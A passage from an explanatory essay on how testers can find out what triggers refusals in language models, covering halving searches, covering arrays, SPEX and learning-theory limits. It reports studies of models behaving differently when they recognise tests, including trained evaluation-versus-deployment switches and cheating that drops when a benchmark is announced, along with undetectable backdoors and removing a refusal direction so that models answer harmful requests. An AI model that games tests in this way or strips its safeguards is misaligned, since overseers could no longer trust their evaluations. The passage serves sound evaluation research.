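A more obvious test is to delete one span at a time and see whether the refusal disappears. This takes 1,000 queries for 1,000 spans, and it finds neither trigger if the report contains two that are each sufficient to cause a refusal. Deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the system refuses all 1,000 shortened versions. Halving would find one of the two. The tester could then remove it, see that the system still refuses, and search again.

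The opposite test, adding one span at a time to a harmless prompt, finds both of these triggers but misses a pair that only works together. A common compromise is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change a span makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the spans. Here is how the three measures describe two simple rules for a prompt that contains both spans.

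| Rule | Delete one span | Add one span to a harmless prompt | Shapley value of each span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either span is enough | Still refuses | Refuses | 0.5 |
| Both spans must be present | Answers | Still answers | 0.5 |

Deletion and addition give opposite results for the two rules. Shapley values split the credit equally in both cases, so they identify the right spans but can't show whether either span is enough on its own or both are needed.

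In the study by Yuan and colleagues, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, beat single-word masking. Redundant triggers in some prompts could explain this result, but the study didn't check for them. Integrated gradients scored between the two, even though it uses the model's gradients, which a black-box tester can't see.

Averages can also miss a trigger altogether. Suppose a system refuses whenever a user's stated job doesn't match the topic. It answers pharmacists about drug doses and locksmiths about locks, but refuses the other two combinations. Across all four prompts, it refuses half the questions from each profession and half the questions on each topic. The average refusal rate is therefore the same for both jobs and both topics, even though the combination of job and topic determines every refusal.

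Under a parity rule, the outcome depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even. If the rule uses five features, a tester who examines every combination of four of them, averaging over the fifth, will see no effect. Changing any one of the five in a particular prompt does reveal the rule, because the outcome flips, but averaging over many prompts hides these flips. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), average effects make it easy to identify the relevant features if the rule is monotone, but a parity rule is not. Pure parity is probably rare in guardrails, but the crossover interactions in earlier sections, where a statement raises refusals of one request and lowers refusals of another, are a milder form of it.

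### Six prompts for ten factors

Sometimes the tester has a list of possible factors but no refusal to start from. Ten yes/no factors, such as a word, a persona or an answer format, give 1,024 combinations. If the tester suspects that a pair of factors is responsible, far fewer prompts will do. A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of factors appears in all four settings (both present, both absent, and each present without the other). Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that covers all pairs of ten factors with six tests, the smallest possible number. With the factors labelled A to J, it gives these prompts:

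| Prompt | Factors present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each factor appears in a different set of three of the last five prompts. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of factors appears together in at least one prompt. No set contains another, so each factor in a pair also appears without the other. Both are absent from the first prompt.

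If the system always refuses when a certain pair of factors is present, at least one of the six prompts will end in a refusal, but the tester won't know which pair caused it. Suppose the system refuses only prompt 4. No single factor can be responsible, since each one also appears in two prompts that the system answered. The only pairs unique to prompt 4 are A with J, D with H, and E with G. If the rule is monotone and involves only two factors, two more prompts are enough to identify the pair. Without monotonicity, there are 12 further candidates of the form "A is present and B is absent", as well as rules with three or more factors.

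The number of prompts in a covering array grows very slowly as factors are added. Twelve prompts cover every triple among the ten factors, and Lawrence and colleagues' formula for pairs implies that 14 prompts would cover every pair among 1,000 factors. Programmers use these arrays to test software, where there is evidence that most errors involve only a few parameters. Nobody has shown the same for refusals. The prompts must also still make sense with about half the factors present, which is easier for ten well-chosen factors than for 1,000 words of a report.

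### What a half-size experiment confuses

A full experiment on three yes/no factors needs eight prompts. Engineers often run only four, chosen so that they can still estimate the effect of each factor. The smaller design loses some information, as the Python example can illustrate. The factors are the word "kill" (rather than "stop"), the complaint about a colleague, and a system prompt that tells the model to be cautious. In the four-prompt design, the cautious system prompt appears only when the other two factors are both present or both absent. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

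| Question | Complaint | Cautious system prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | No | Yes | 25% |
| "kill" | No | No | 35% |
| "stop" | Yes | No | 25% |
| "kill" | Yes | Yes | 75% |

One explanation is that the system prompt does nothing. The complaint then has no effect on "stop" but raises refusals of "kill" from 35 to 75 percent, an interaction of 40 points. Another explanation, which gives the same four rates, is that there is no interaction. The system refuses 5 percent of the time by default, "kill" adds 30 points, and the complaint and the system prompt add 20 each.

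The two explanations fit equally well because the design uses the same combination of refusal rates to estimate both effects. The estimated effect of the system prompt is the average of the first and last rates minus the average of the middle two, or 50 − 30 = 20 points. The interaction contrast is 75 − 25 − 35 + 25 = 40 points, and it will be twice the estimated effect whatever the rates are. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes this as losing the ability to estimate one effect separately from the other. More runs of the same four prompts can't separate the effects, but a fifth prompt can. If that prompt contained "stop" but had no complaint and no system prompt, its refusal rate would be 25 percent under the first explanation and 5 percent under the second.

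The same problem affects the other factors, since the design also cannot separate the effect of "kill" from the interaction between the complaint and the system prompt. Half-size designs make sense when interactions are small, but that is a poor assumption for refusals, given the interactions of 67 and 94 points in the biology and deflection experiments. Drawing combinations at random, as the persona study did, avoids tying one factor to the others in this way.

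### What learning theory says about the minimum

How much could a cleverer design save? Theorists study this question for rules that depend on only d of n yes/no features, where the learner doesn't know which d. They call such rules juntas. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, show that a method which chooses each query in light of earlier answers, and may use random choices, needs a number of queries on the order of

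d × log n + 2^d

if it may fail with some small fixed probability. "On the order of" means that the formula leaves out constant factors, so the figures below, with logarithms to base 2, only indicate the scale.

| Relevant features among 1,000 | d × log n | 2^d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 82 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,776 |

The term d × log n is roughly the number of queries needed for halving, about ten for each relevant feature when there are 1,000 features. The term 2^d is the number needed to see what the rule does with each combination of the relevant features, and these queries are necessary even if the learner already knows which features matter. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) explains that a learner who makes fewer than half of 2^d queries has no information about at least half of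 the rule's outputs. The length of the prompt therefore matters much less than the complexity of the rule. Going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles the first term, but each additional relevant feature doubles the second.

The 2^d term also reflects how many prompts a tester may need to get a first refusal. Suppose the system refuses only when five features are present. A prompt that includes each feature independently with probability one half will contain all five about one time in 32. The tester needs about 95 such prompts for a 95 percent chance of at least one refusal, and can then find the five features by halving. If the rule requires 20 features, the first refusal takes about a million prompts on average.

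A tester who wants certainty instead of a high probability of success needs more queries. Bshouty and Costa put the number between the order of 2^d × log n and d times that, or roughly 320 to 1,600 for five relevant features (d) among 1,000 (n). For the lower figure, they suppose that the tester never tries one setting of some five features and that the system answers every query. The system might never refuse, or it might refuse only at the untried setting. To rule out the second possibility, the tester's prompts must form a covering array, which includes every setting of every group of five features.

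All these figures assume the tester can choose the prompts. Someone who has only a log of random prompts and their outcomes faces a much harder computation. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the fastest known method for random examples takes time growing as n raised to a power proportional to d. With chosen queries, the time is polynomial in n and 2^d.

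The bounds also assume that the rule has no randomness and that the tester has a complete list of features and can switch each one on and off independently. With natural language, the tester has to guess the list. If the trigger is the angry tone of a paragraph but the listed features are individual words, many features are relevant instead of one.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for interactions among up to about 1,000 features of a single prompt. Beyond finding a trigger, the method is meant to produce a simplified formula that predicts how the model would respond if any set of those features were missing.

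SPEX first replaces chosen words or sentences with a placeholder, sends the masked prompt to the model and records a score. In a test on film reviews, the score measured how strongly the model classified the review as positive. When the model generated text, the score was usually based on how likely the model was to produce its original answer again.

The method then applies a Fourier transform to these scores, which rewrites a function as a sum of parity patterns, with one coefficient for each possible set of features. With only two features, the coefficient for the pair is a quarter of the interaction contrast, and that for a single feature is minus half its average effect. For the earlier refusal rates of 2, 20, 10 and 60 percent, the coefficients are −17 points for "kill", −12 for the complaint and 8 for the pair, plus a constant of 23. Reversing the signs of the two single-feature coefficients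 and adding all four numbers gives the rate with both features present, 23 + 17 + 12 + 8 = 60.

The function for a prompt with 1,000 features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX relies on the function being sparse, meaning that almost all of its coefficients are close to zero, and Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail otherwise. For film reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, its formulas used 86 coefficients on average and explained 73 percent of the variation in scores across random masks. The best methods without interactions explained 61 percent.

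SPEX uses structured groups of 256 masks to find the large coefficients without testing every mask. Transforming the scores from one group gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full function is included in exactly one of them. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient and a lot of very small ones.

SPEX still has to work out which features that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the group of masks with certain features switched, so that masked words become visible and visible words masked. This reverses the coefficient's sign only if the switch affects an odd number of its features. Over many switches, the signs form a signature that identifies the set of features. Kang and colleagues take the switches from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. At their settings, the basic decoder succeeds if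 the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. This can leave another sum with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then identify and subtract in the same way. SPEX groups the coefficients in three independent ways, which makes it less likely that two large ones are always in the same sum.

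### The bill for 1,000 features

The search takes approximately C × 2^b × t × log n queries. With C = 3 groupings, b = 8 (2⁸ = 256 masks per group) and t = 5 for the decoder, a search over n = 1,000 features takes 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,000 queries.

The exact number of queries is 43,008. Error-correcting codes come in fixed sizes, and a code of length 1,023 has room for only 973 features, so 1,000 features need the next size up, which uses 55 switches. Including the original, unswitched group, that makes 56 versions of each of the 3 × 256 masks. Lowering b to 4 cuts the total to 2,688 queries but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

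That is many more than the 20 queries it took to find a pair by halving, but far fewer than the roughly 8 trillion possible sets of five features. The extra queries are worth making when the tester doesn't know whether the features act as alternatives, act together or interact in a more complicated way. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a trivial version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed this mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction between these and the words "pulling" and "lever". That combination is typical of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was responding to the original instead.

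In *ProxySPEX*, a largely overlapping team (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the number of queries. They observed that large interactions tend to be hierarchical, so if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. ProxySPEX masks features at random, fits gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the scores, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set.

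On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally accurate formulas. The texts in these tests had at most 512 features, and each text with n features received between two and eight times n × log n queries. The same rule gives about 20,000 to 80,000 queries for 1,000 features, so these tests don't show that 4,300 would be enough. ProxySPEX's trees also performed worse in simulations with a few random five-way parity patterns and no smaller interactions accompanying them, a weakness that SPEX's design does not share.

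### Would it work for refusals?

Neither paper tests its method on refusals. Their experiments cover tasks such as sentiment, question answering and images, and all use graded scores. A black-box tester sees only whether the model refused, which makes a large difference to the number of queries needed when a trigger has many parts.

Suppose the system refuses a report only because 20 particular words occur in it together. Masking about half the words at random leaves all 20 visible in only about one version in a million. A tester who tries 43,008 masked versions should therefore expect no refusals, even though the system refuses the original every time. A graded score could still help, because it might rise slightly when 12 of the 20 words are visible.

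A tester can get a graded score by running each masked prompt many times and measuring the refusal rate. Ten runs each would turn 43,008 queries into 430,080, and the rate would still be zero for prompts that the system never refuses. Some providers disclose the probabilities of the model's next words, which the SPEX experiments used for GPT-4o mini. These probabilities could show how likely the model is to repeat its original refusal, but a differently worded refusal would count as a change. They also give no information about a separate filter that blocks the request before the model reads it.

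Masking also produces prompts unlike anything a user would send. A model might decline to summarize a report with half its words missing because the text makes no sense, and a filter might miss a dangerous topic that is obvious in the full text. SPEX and ProxySPEX also measure their accuracy on randomly masked prompts, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the intact prompt. For a single unexplained refusal, halving is the better start. The tester can start with whole paragraphs as spans so that the text stays readable, and save the methods that need more queries for cases where the model answers both halves or the results contradict one another.

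### Triggers that nobody has seen

An auditor who doesn't have a refused prompt has to find one first. If a trigger occurs in ordinary use, the simplest method is to send realistic prompts until the system refuses. For a trigger that appears in one prompt out of 1,000, about 3,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The auditor can then explain the refusal with perhaps a few dozen more queries, or a few hundred if the system's responses vary.

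This doesn't work for a trigger that never occurs by accident. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a harmless example, a test string that makes the API return a refusal so that developers can check how their programs handle one. The string consists of a fixed prefix and 64 hexadecimal digits. Each digit has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible strings.

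An auditor who knew the prefix and had sent a billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ strings, less than one in 10⁵⁰ of the total. Cleverer methods don't help if, as seems likely, a string with 63 correct digits gets the same ordinary answer as one with none, because the auditor can't tell which guesses are closer. In the terms of the learning bound, the digits amount to 256 yes/no features that all have to be right, so the 2^d term makes the search infeasible.

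Yet if the string were one of 1,000 spans in a report, repeatedly halving the report would find it in ten queries. A single query containing the string is also enough to show that the trigger exists, so the trigger is identifiable with black-box access. But only someone who already has the string can send that query.

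## Which rules can no set of queries tell apart?

A tester who never sends the 64-digit string won't find out what the system does with it, and the same is true of any untested prompt. Suppose ten yes/no features describe every prompt of interest, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and the system either always refuses an input or always answers it. After a tester has tried 500 of these inputs, the system could still refuse or answer each of the other 524, so 2⁵²⁴ rules (a 158-digit number) fit the results.

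Testing all 1,024 inputs would remove this uncertainty but would not show how the system reaches its decisions, because different computations can produce the same 1,024 outputs.

### How assumptions fill in the untested inputs

Testers usually make an assumption that excludes most of the remaining rules. If they assume the rule depends on at most two of the ten features, for example, only 472 rules are possible before any testing, and 500 randomly chosen inputs will almost certainly leave just one. But if they choose 500 inputs that all omit the complaint about the colleague, and the system answers every one, 20 rules still fit, including never refusing, refusing after any complaint, and refusing "kill" after a complaint.

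The two-feature assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the system refuses only when all ten features are present. A random set of 500 inputs misses the one input with all ten about half the time. A tester who misses it would see no refusals and conclude, from the assumption, that the system never refuses.

How much monotonicity helps depends on the system's rule. If the system answers the input with all ten features, it must answer the other 1,023 as well, so one test is enough. If instead it answers all 210 inputs with four features and refuses all 210 with six, those 420 tests also settle every input with fewer than four features or more than six, but not the 252 inputs with exactly five. If the tester spends the remaining 80 tests on these, 172 remain untested and 2¹⁷² rules fit the results.

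A third possible assumption is smoothness, that similar prompts have similar refusal probabilities. Suppose changing one feature can move the refusal probability by at most 5 percentage points. If the system refuses a tested prompt 3 percent of the time, it refuses at most 8 percent of the time on any prompt that differs in one feature. Earlier experiments give little support for this assumption, since naming a different protein or adding one sentence raised some refusal rates by 75 points or more.

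Test results can refute these assumptions. For example, if two inputs share the features assumed to matter but get different outcomes, some other feature must matter. But if the tester finds no such pair, the assumption may still be false for untested inputs.

### One rule, two mechanisms

Suppose "kill" and the complaint are the only features, and the tester knows that the system refuses only when both are present. One mechanism that does this gives one point for each feature and refuses at two points. Another checks directly for the combination.

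| Input | Points | Refuse at two points | Refuse if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop", no complaint | 0 | answer | answer |
| "kill", no complaint | 1 | answer | answer |
| "stop", complaint | 1 | answer | answer |
| "kill", complaint | 2 | refuse | refuse |

These mechanisms are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probability to everything the tester could observe, so no number of runs would tell them apart. The difference matters when a developer wants to change the system. Lowering the threshold to one point would make the first mechanism refuse "kill" in an empty conversation, but the second mechanism has no threshold to lower.

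A tester could try to tell the two mechanisms apart by adding a third feature, such as an earlier message containing a threat. If the threat also counts for one point, the first mechanism refuses when a threat and a complaint occur together, even without "kill", and the second does not. But a mechanism with a list of three forbidden pairs would match the score on all eight combinations of the three features. With ten such features, the list would need 45 pairs. The tester may then find the score more plausible because it is simpler, but the outputs can't confirm that judgment.

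Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put the problem in general form. Let o be what one can observe and z a hidden attribute or mechanism. Any account of how the two are related can be written as

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is the probability of observation o, and q(z | o) is the account's probability for hidden possibility z given o. Summing the right-hand side over all z gives p(o) for any q.

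For instance, suppose "kill" after the complaint leads to 60 refusals in 100 runs, and z is whether a filter or the model made the decision. The filter could have made all 60 refusals, the model could have made all 60, or each could have made 30. The expected refusal rate is 60 percent in all three cases. With ten thousand more runs, the tester could measure that rate more precisely but still couldn't tell which case is true.

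The argument assumes that nothing restricts q. A tester who knows that the system has no filter can rule out the first and third accounts. New evidence can also help. If the API marks filtered replies, as Anthropic's does, the tester also observes z. Mukundan and colleagues accept both restricting q and gathering new evidence as solutions, but they caution that a built-in preference for certain models can select an explanation that the data haven't identified. The formula doesn't make the rival explanations plausible, but someone who rejects them needs a reason other than the refusal rate.

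### Bad intent or suspicious words?

The reason for a refusal is hardest to find when the supposed cause is the user's intent. A tester can add or remove the sentence "I want to manipulate my opponent", but cannot set the intent itself. The system has no direct access to intent either. The probability of refusal, R, depends only on content and context, so it is the same for a novelist and a burglar who send identical conversations. The claim that a model "refuses bad intent" can only mean that the model infers an intent from the text and refuses when the inferred intent is bad.

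The rival explanation is that certain cues, such as threatening words, trigger refusals directly. Bad intent and these cues usually occur together, so both explanations predict the same refusals for most natural prompts but differ on less common ones.

| Prompt | If inferred intent decides | If cues decide |
|---|---|---|
| States a harmful aim in the usual words | refuse | refuse |
| Makes an ordinary request without such words | answer | answer |
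| Asks for a translation of a threat the user received | answer | refuse |
| Makes a harmful aim clear without the usual words | refuse | answer |

The safe questions in XSTest resemble the third row, and Llama 2's many refusals of them favour the cue explanation for that model. But if a system translates the threat, a defender of the cue explanation can add an exception for translations. With enough exceptions, a list of cues can match an inference about intent on every prompt anyone has tested. Testing can still rule out short lists, because a list would have to be very long to explain refusals that persist when the tester expresses the same harmful aim in many new wordings and several languages.

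In Kanke's experiment, after the sentence about manipulating an opponent, Claude Opus 4.7 refused most requests for red herrings but few for whataboutism. Because the sentence was the same in both cases, the difference can't be explained by a rule of refusing whenever the stated aim is bad, or by a rule that looks only for the words in that sentence. Changing the stated motive can also have inconsistent effects. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), some research motivations produced more refusals when the model reasoned before acting, but fewer when it did not.

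Mukundan and colleagues discuss the same problem as one of construct validity, which concerns whether a measurement supports the meaning people give it. For example, a hiring model may accurately predict how long employees stay, but an employer who treats its score as a measure of diligence ignores the effect of working conditions and other job offers. They also warn that randomly splitting a dataset into training and test halves can leave the same artefact in both. If a tester writes all the malicious prompts with the same few phrases, a cue list fitted to one half and the rule "bad intent" will both predict the refusals in the other half very well.

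### An argument about safety tests

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026), Santos-Grueiro asks whether good behaviour in tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms everywhere. The argument has three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is testing it.
- At least two hypotheses about the model agree on every tested interaction and disagree elsewhere.

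The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. Both hypotheses predict the same replies throughout the test, so every possible transcript is equally likely under both, and no analysis of the transcripts can favour either one. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

The proof is valid, but the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Any two of the 2⁵²⁴ rules in the opening example satisfy it. The proof would work without the second assumption, but that assumption gives a reason to expect the untested cases to differ systematically from the tested ones. If they do, more tests of the same kind would not help.

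Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to behave this way, outputting the label "refuse" if the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" if it announced deployment. With the system prompts used in training, it chose the right label for every new request. About 1,500 training examples were enough, which Santos-Grueiro uses to answer the objection that training favours simpler rules. But the examples taught the switch explicitly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would create one. A black-box tester could also have found the switch by sending the other system prompt, so the model illustrates untested inputs rather than observational equivalence.

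When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model produced neither label two thirds of the time. It answered "refuse" in 458 of 1,440 cases when the new wording indicated an evaluation and in 501 of 1,440 when it indicated deployment. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to the idea of a test.

For refusals, the argument applies to claims about untested prompts and about why a model refuses. It doesn't affect the refusal rate measured on tested prompts. Santos-Grueiro agrees that benchmarks can be valid within the tested domain, and that narrowing the set of hypotheses could in principle make it possible to identify the true one.

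In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large errors can be when a condition is rare in tests but common in use. For example, a carmaker might hardly test a self-driving car in snow, then sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose a condition that always causes a refusal appears in one of every 10,000 test prompts but in half of real conversations. A random sample of 1,000 test prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Srivastava's bound implies that any method of estimating the refusal rate in real use from such a sample will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for some system. The bound assumes that the tester only samples from the usual test prompts, so it doesn't apply to a tester who suspects a particular condition and tests for it directly.

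Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a condition in it that no feasible black-box test will detect.

### Systems that recognize a test

A more ordinary hidden condition is whether the model classifies a conversation as a test. The tester can announce a test, but can't guarantee that the model will classify an unannounced one as normal use.

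Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6 percent when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities, and 79.8 percent when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its limits. The gap between the first and last groups is 45 points, or 35 if every prompt gets equal weight, but it is still only a correlation, because some prompts may both look like tests and invite refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the reasoning, which changed how often the model complied. This effect is hard to interpret because the paper's results and discussion sections report it in opposite directions.

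A model may behave differently in tests even if its reasoning never mentions them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in normal use. After they suppressed every detected mention of testing, one model still used type hints more often in tests by 7 points, and a smaller model by 65 points.

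Recognizing a test and refusing can also be hard to separate inside a model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026) found neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. They held 30,000 of these neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning. On questions where the model mentioned no test with or without this change, refusals fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent. When the team did the same to randomly chosen neurons, the refusal rate was 54.5 percent. About half of the overall drop in refusals came from a component of the neurons' output tied to refusal itself. Fewer refusals after such a change therefore do not prove that the model had been refusing because it recognized a test.

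Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore affect its behavior more than recognizing that it is being tested.

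The effect also varies between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57 to 53 percent. This is a minimal pair in context, but it covers a single task and has no placebo line, and peralice calls the result tentative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on whether recognizing a test changes behaviour as mixed.

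A model can treat tests differently from normal use only to the extent that it can tell the two apart. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit of this kind from information theory, and a simpler version can be calculated from the accuracy of the best possible detector. Suppose half of a set of conversations are tests, and that detector classifies 55 percent of the set correctly. The model's average refusal rates in tests and in normal use can then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

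Most tests are much easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. This seemed to be largely because of obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises such tests could behave in almost any other way in real use, and the tests would not show it.

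### When a prediction is enough

Many users want to know how often a model will refuse the prompts they plan to send and don't need to know why. Random sampling can estimate that rate without any assumption about the form of the rule. Suppose the tester chooses the 500 inputs in the opening example at random and the system refuses 50 of them. The tester still can't tell whether the system will refuse any particular untested input, but can say with 95 percent confidence that it refuses between about 6 and 14 percent of the remaining 524.

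Mukundan and colleagues likewise observe that a forecast can be identifiable even if its explanation is not. If several explanations remain, they suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. A law office choosing between two models can pick the one that refuses fewer of its own prompts, whether the refusals come from a filter or from training. But a developer deciding whether to retrain the model or repair the filter needs to know whether training or the filter causes the refusals.

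Williams and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on a large scale, though for misbehaviour rather than refusals. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These conversations looked much more like real use to the detector than traditional tests did. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

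The forecasts were less impressive compared with assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, although they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21, which the team attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

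Outside testers rarely have access to a company's recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source helps much with very rare events, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

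## What does a refusal direction inside the model show?

Researchers who can read a model's activations have evidence that black-box testers lack. Much of their work on refusals concerns refusal directions, which are directions in activation space along which a model's tendency to refuse rises or falls.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. Harmful requests, which models usually refuse, tend to produce points in one region and harmless requests in another. The simplest candidate for a refusal direction is the arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group.

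### Difference in means

To find this arrow, researchers choose a layer and a token position, average the activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The following example uses invented activations with two numbers each. Real activations contain thousands, but the method is the same.

| Prompts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
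| Harmful | (4, 3) and (6, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Harmless | (1, −3) and (3, −1) | (2, −2) |

The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activation onto this direction:

score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average −0.4, so the midpoint is 2.1. A new prompt with the activation (4, 1) scores 3.2, which puts it on the harmful side. A prompt with the activation (0, 4) also scores 3.2, although the two activations have little in common, because the projection reduces each activation to a single number.

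### Why researchers change the activation

A model may refuse prompts that score high on the direction more often than other prompts even if the direction plays no part in its decision, because the score could track some other feature of the prompt that causes the refusal. Similarly, a thermometer's reading predicts how many people are wearing coats because both depend on the air temperature, but warming the thermometer with your hand wouldn't change how many people wear them.

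To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activation and let the model finish its computation. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (3, −1) gives (6, 3) and raises the score from 1 to 6. The prompt is the same, so if the model now refuses, the change in the activation must be the cause.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this experiment on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and several token positions. With so few prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, some direction would separate almost any two groups of prompts, even random ones. They therefore chose the candidate direction that had the best effect on refusals in a separate set of prompts, then tested it on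 other prompts.

Adding the chosen direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the activations' component along that direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

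The paper's claim that the direction is "necessary" for refusal was too strong for some of its own results. Llama 2 models with their original system prompt still did not give a harmful answer in most cases after the direction was removed, so some other part of the computation must have prevented it.

If adding a direction makes a model refuse, then adding it is sufficient to cause refusal, but a particular refusal in ordinary use may have come about differently. Similarly, pulling the handbrake is sufficient to stop a car, but drivers normally use the foot brake.

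The direction also affects more than refusals. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed the difference-in-means direction from seven models and gave them TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores fell by 3 to 8 points.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the idea of a single direction. They searched by optimization, repeatedly adjusting a direction to strengthen its effect on refusals while limiting its effect on harmless answers. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights, and any direction in a refusal cone should affect refusals.

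A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because one mechanism can respond to many directions. Suppose the tendency to refuse in the two-number example depends only on the score. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 0.6, adding (0, 1) raises it by 0.8, and any mixture of the two raises it too. Removing a direction can also suppress refusal even if it isn't the direction the model uses. Setting the first number of the harmful average to zero lowers its score from 4.6 to 1.6, which is below the midpoint.

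The team found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms what it receives. They therefore used a stricter test and searched for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that removing one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, all of which affected refusals more than random directions did. In the small Gemma model they studied most closely, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

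This is fairly good evidence that more than one mechanism can produce refusals. It is weaker evidence that models normally use all of these mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues searched for anything that would change refusals. They also guided the search with example responses from models altered with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that using the same target responses throughout may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. They did show that text can affect one of the independent directions, but they had optimized the text to do so.

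### Different reasons for refusing

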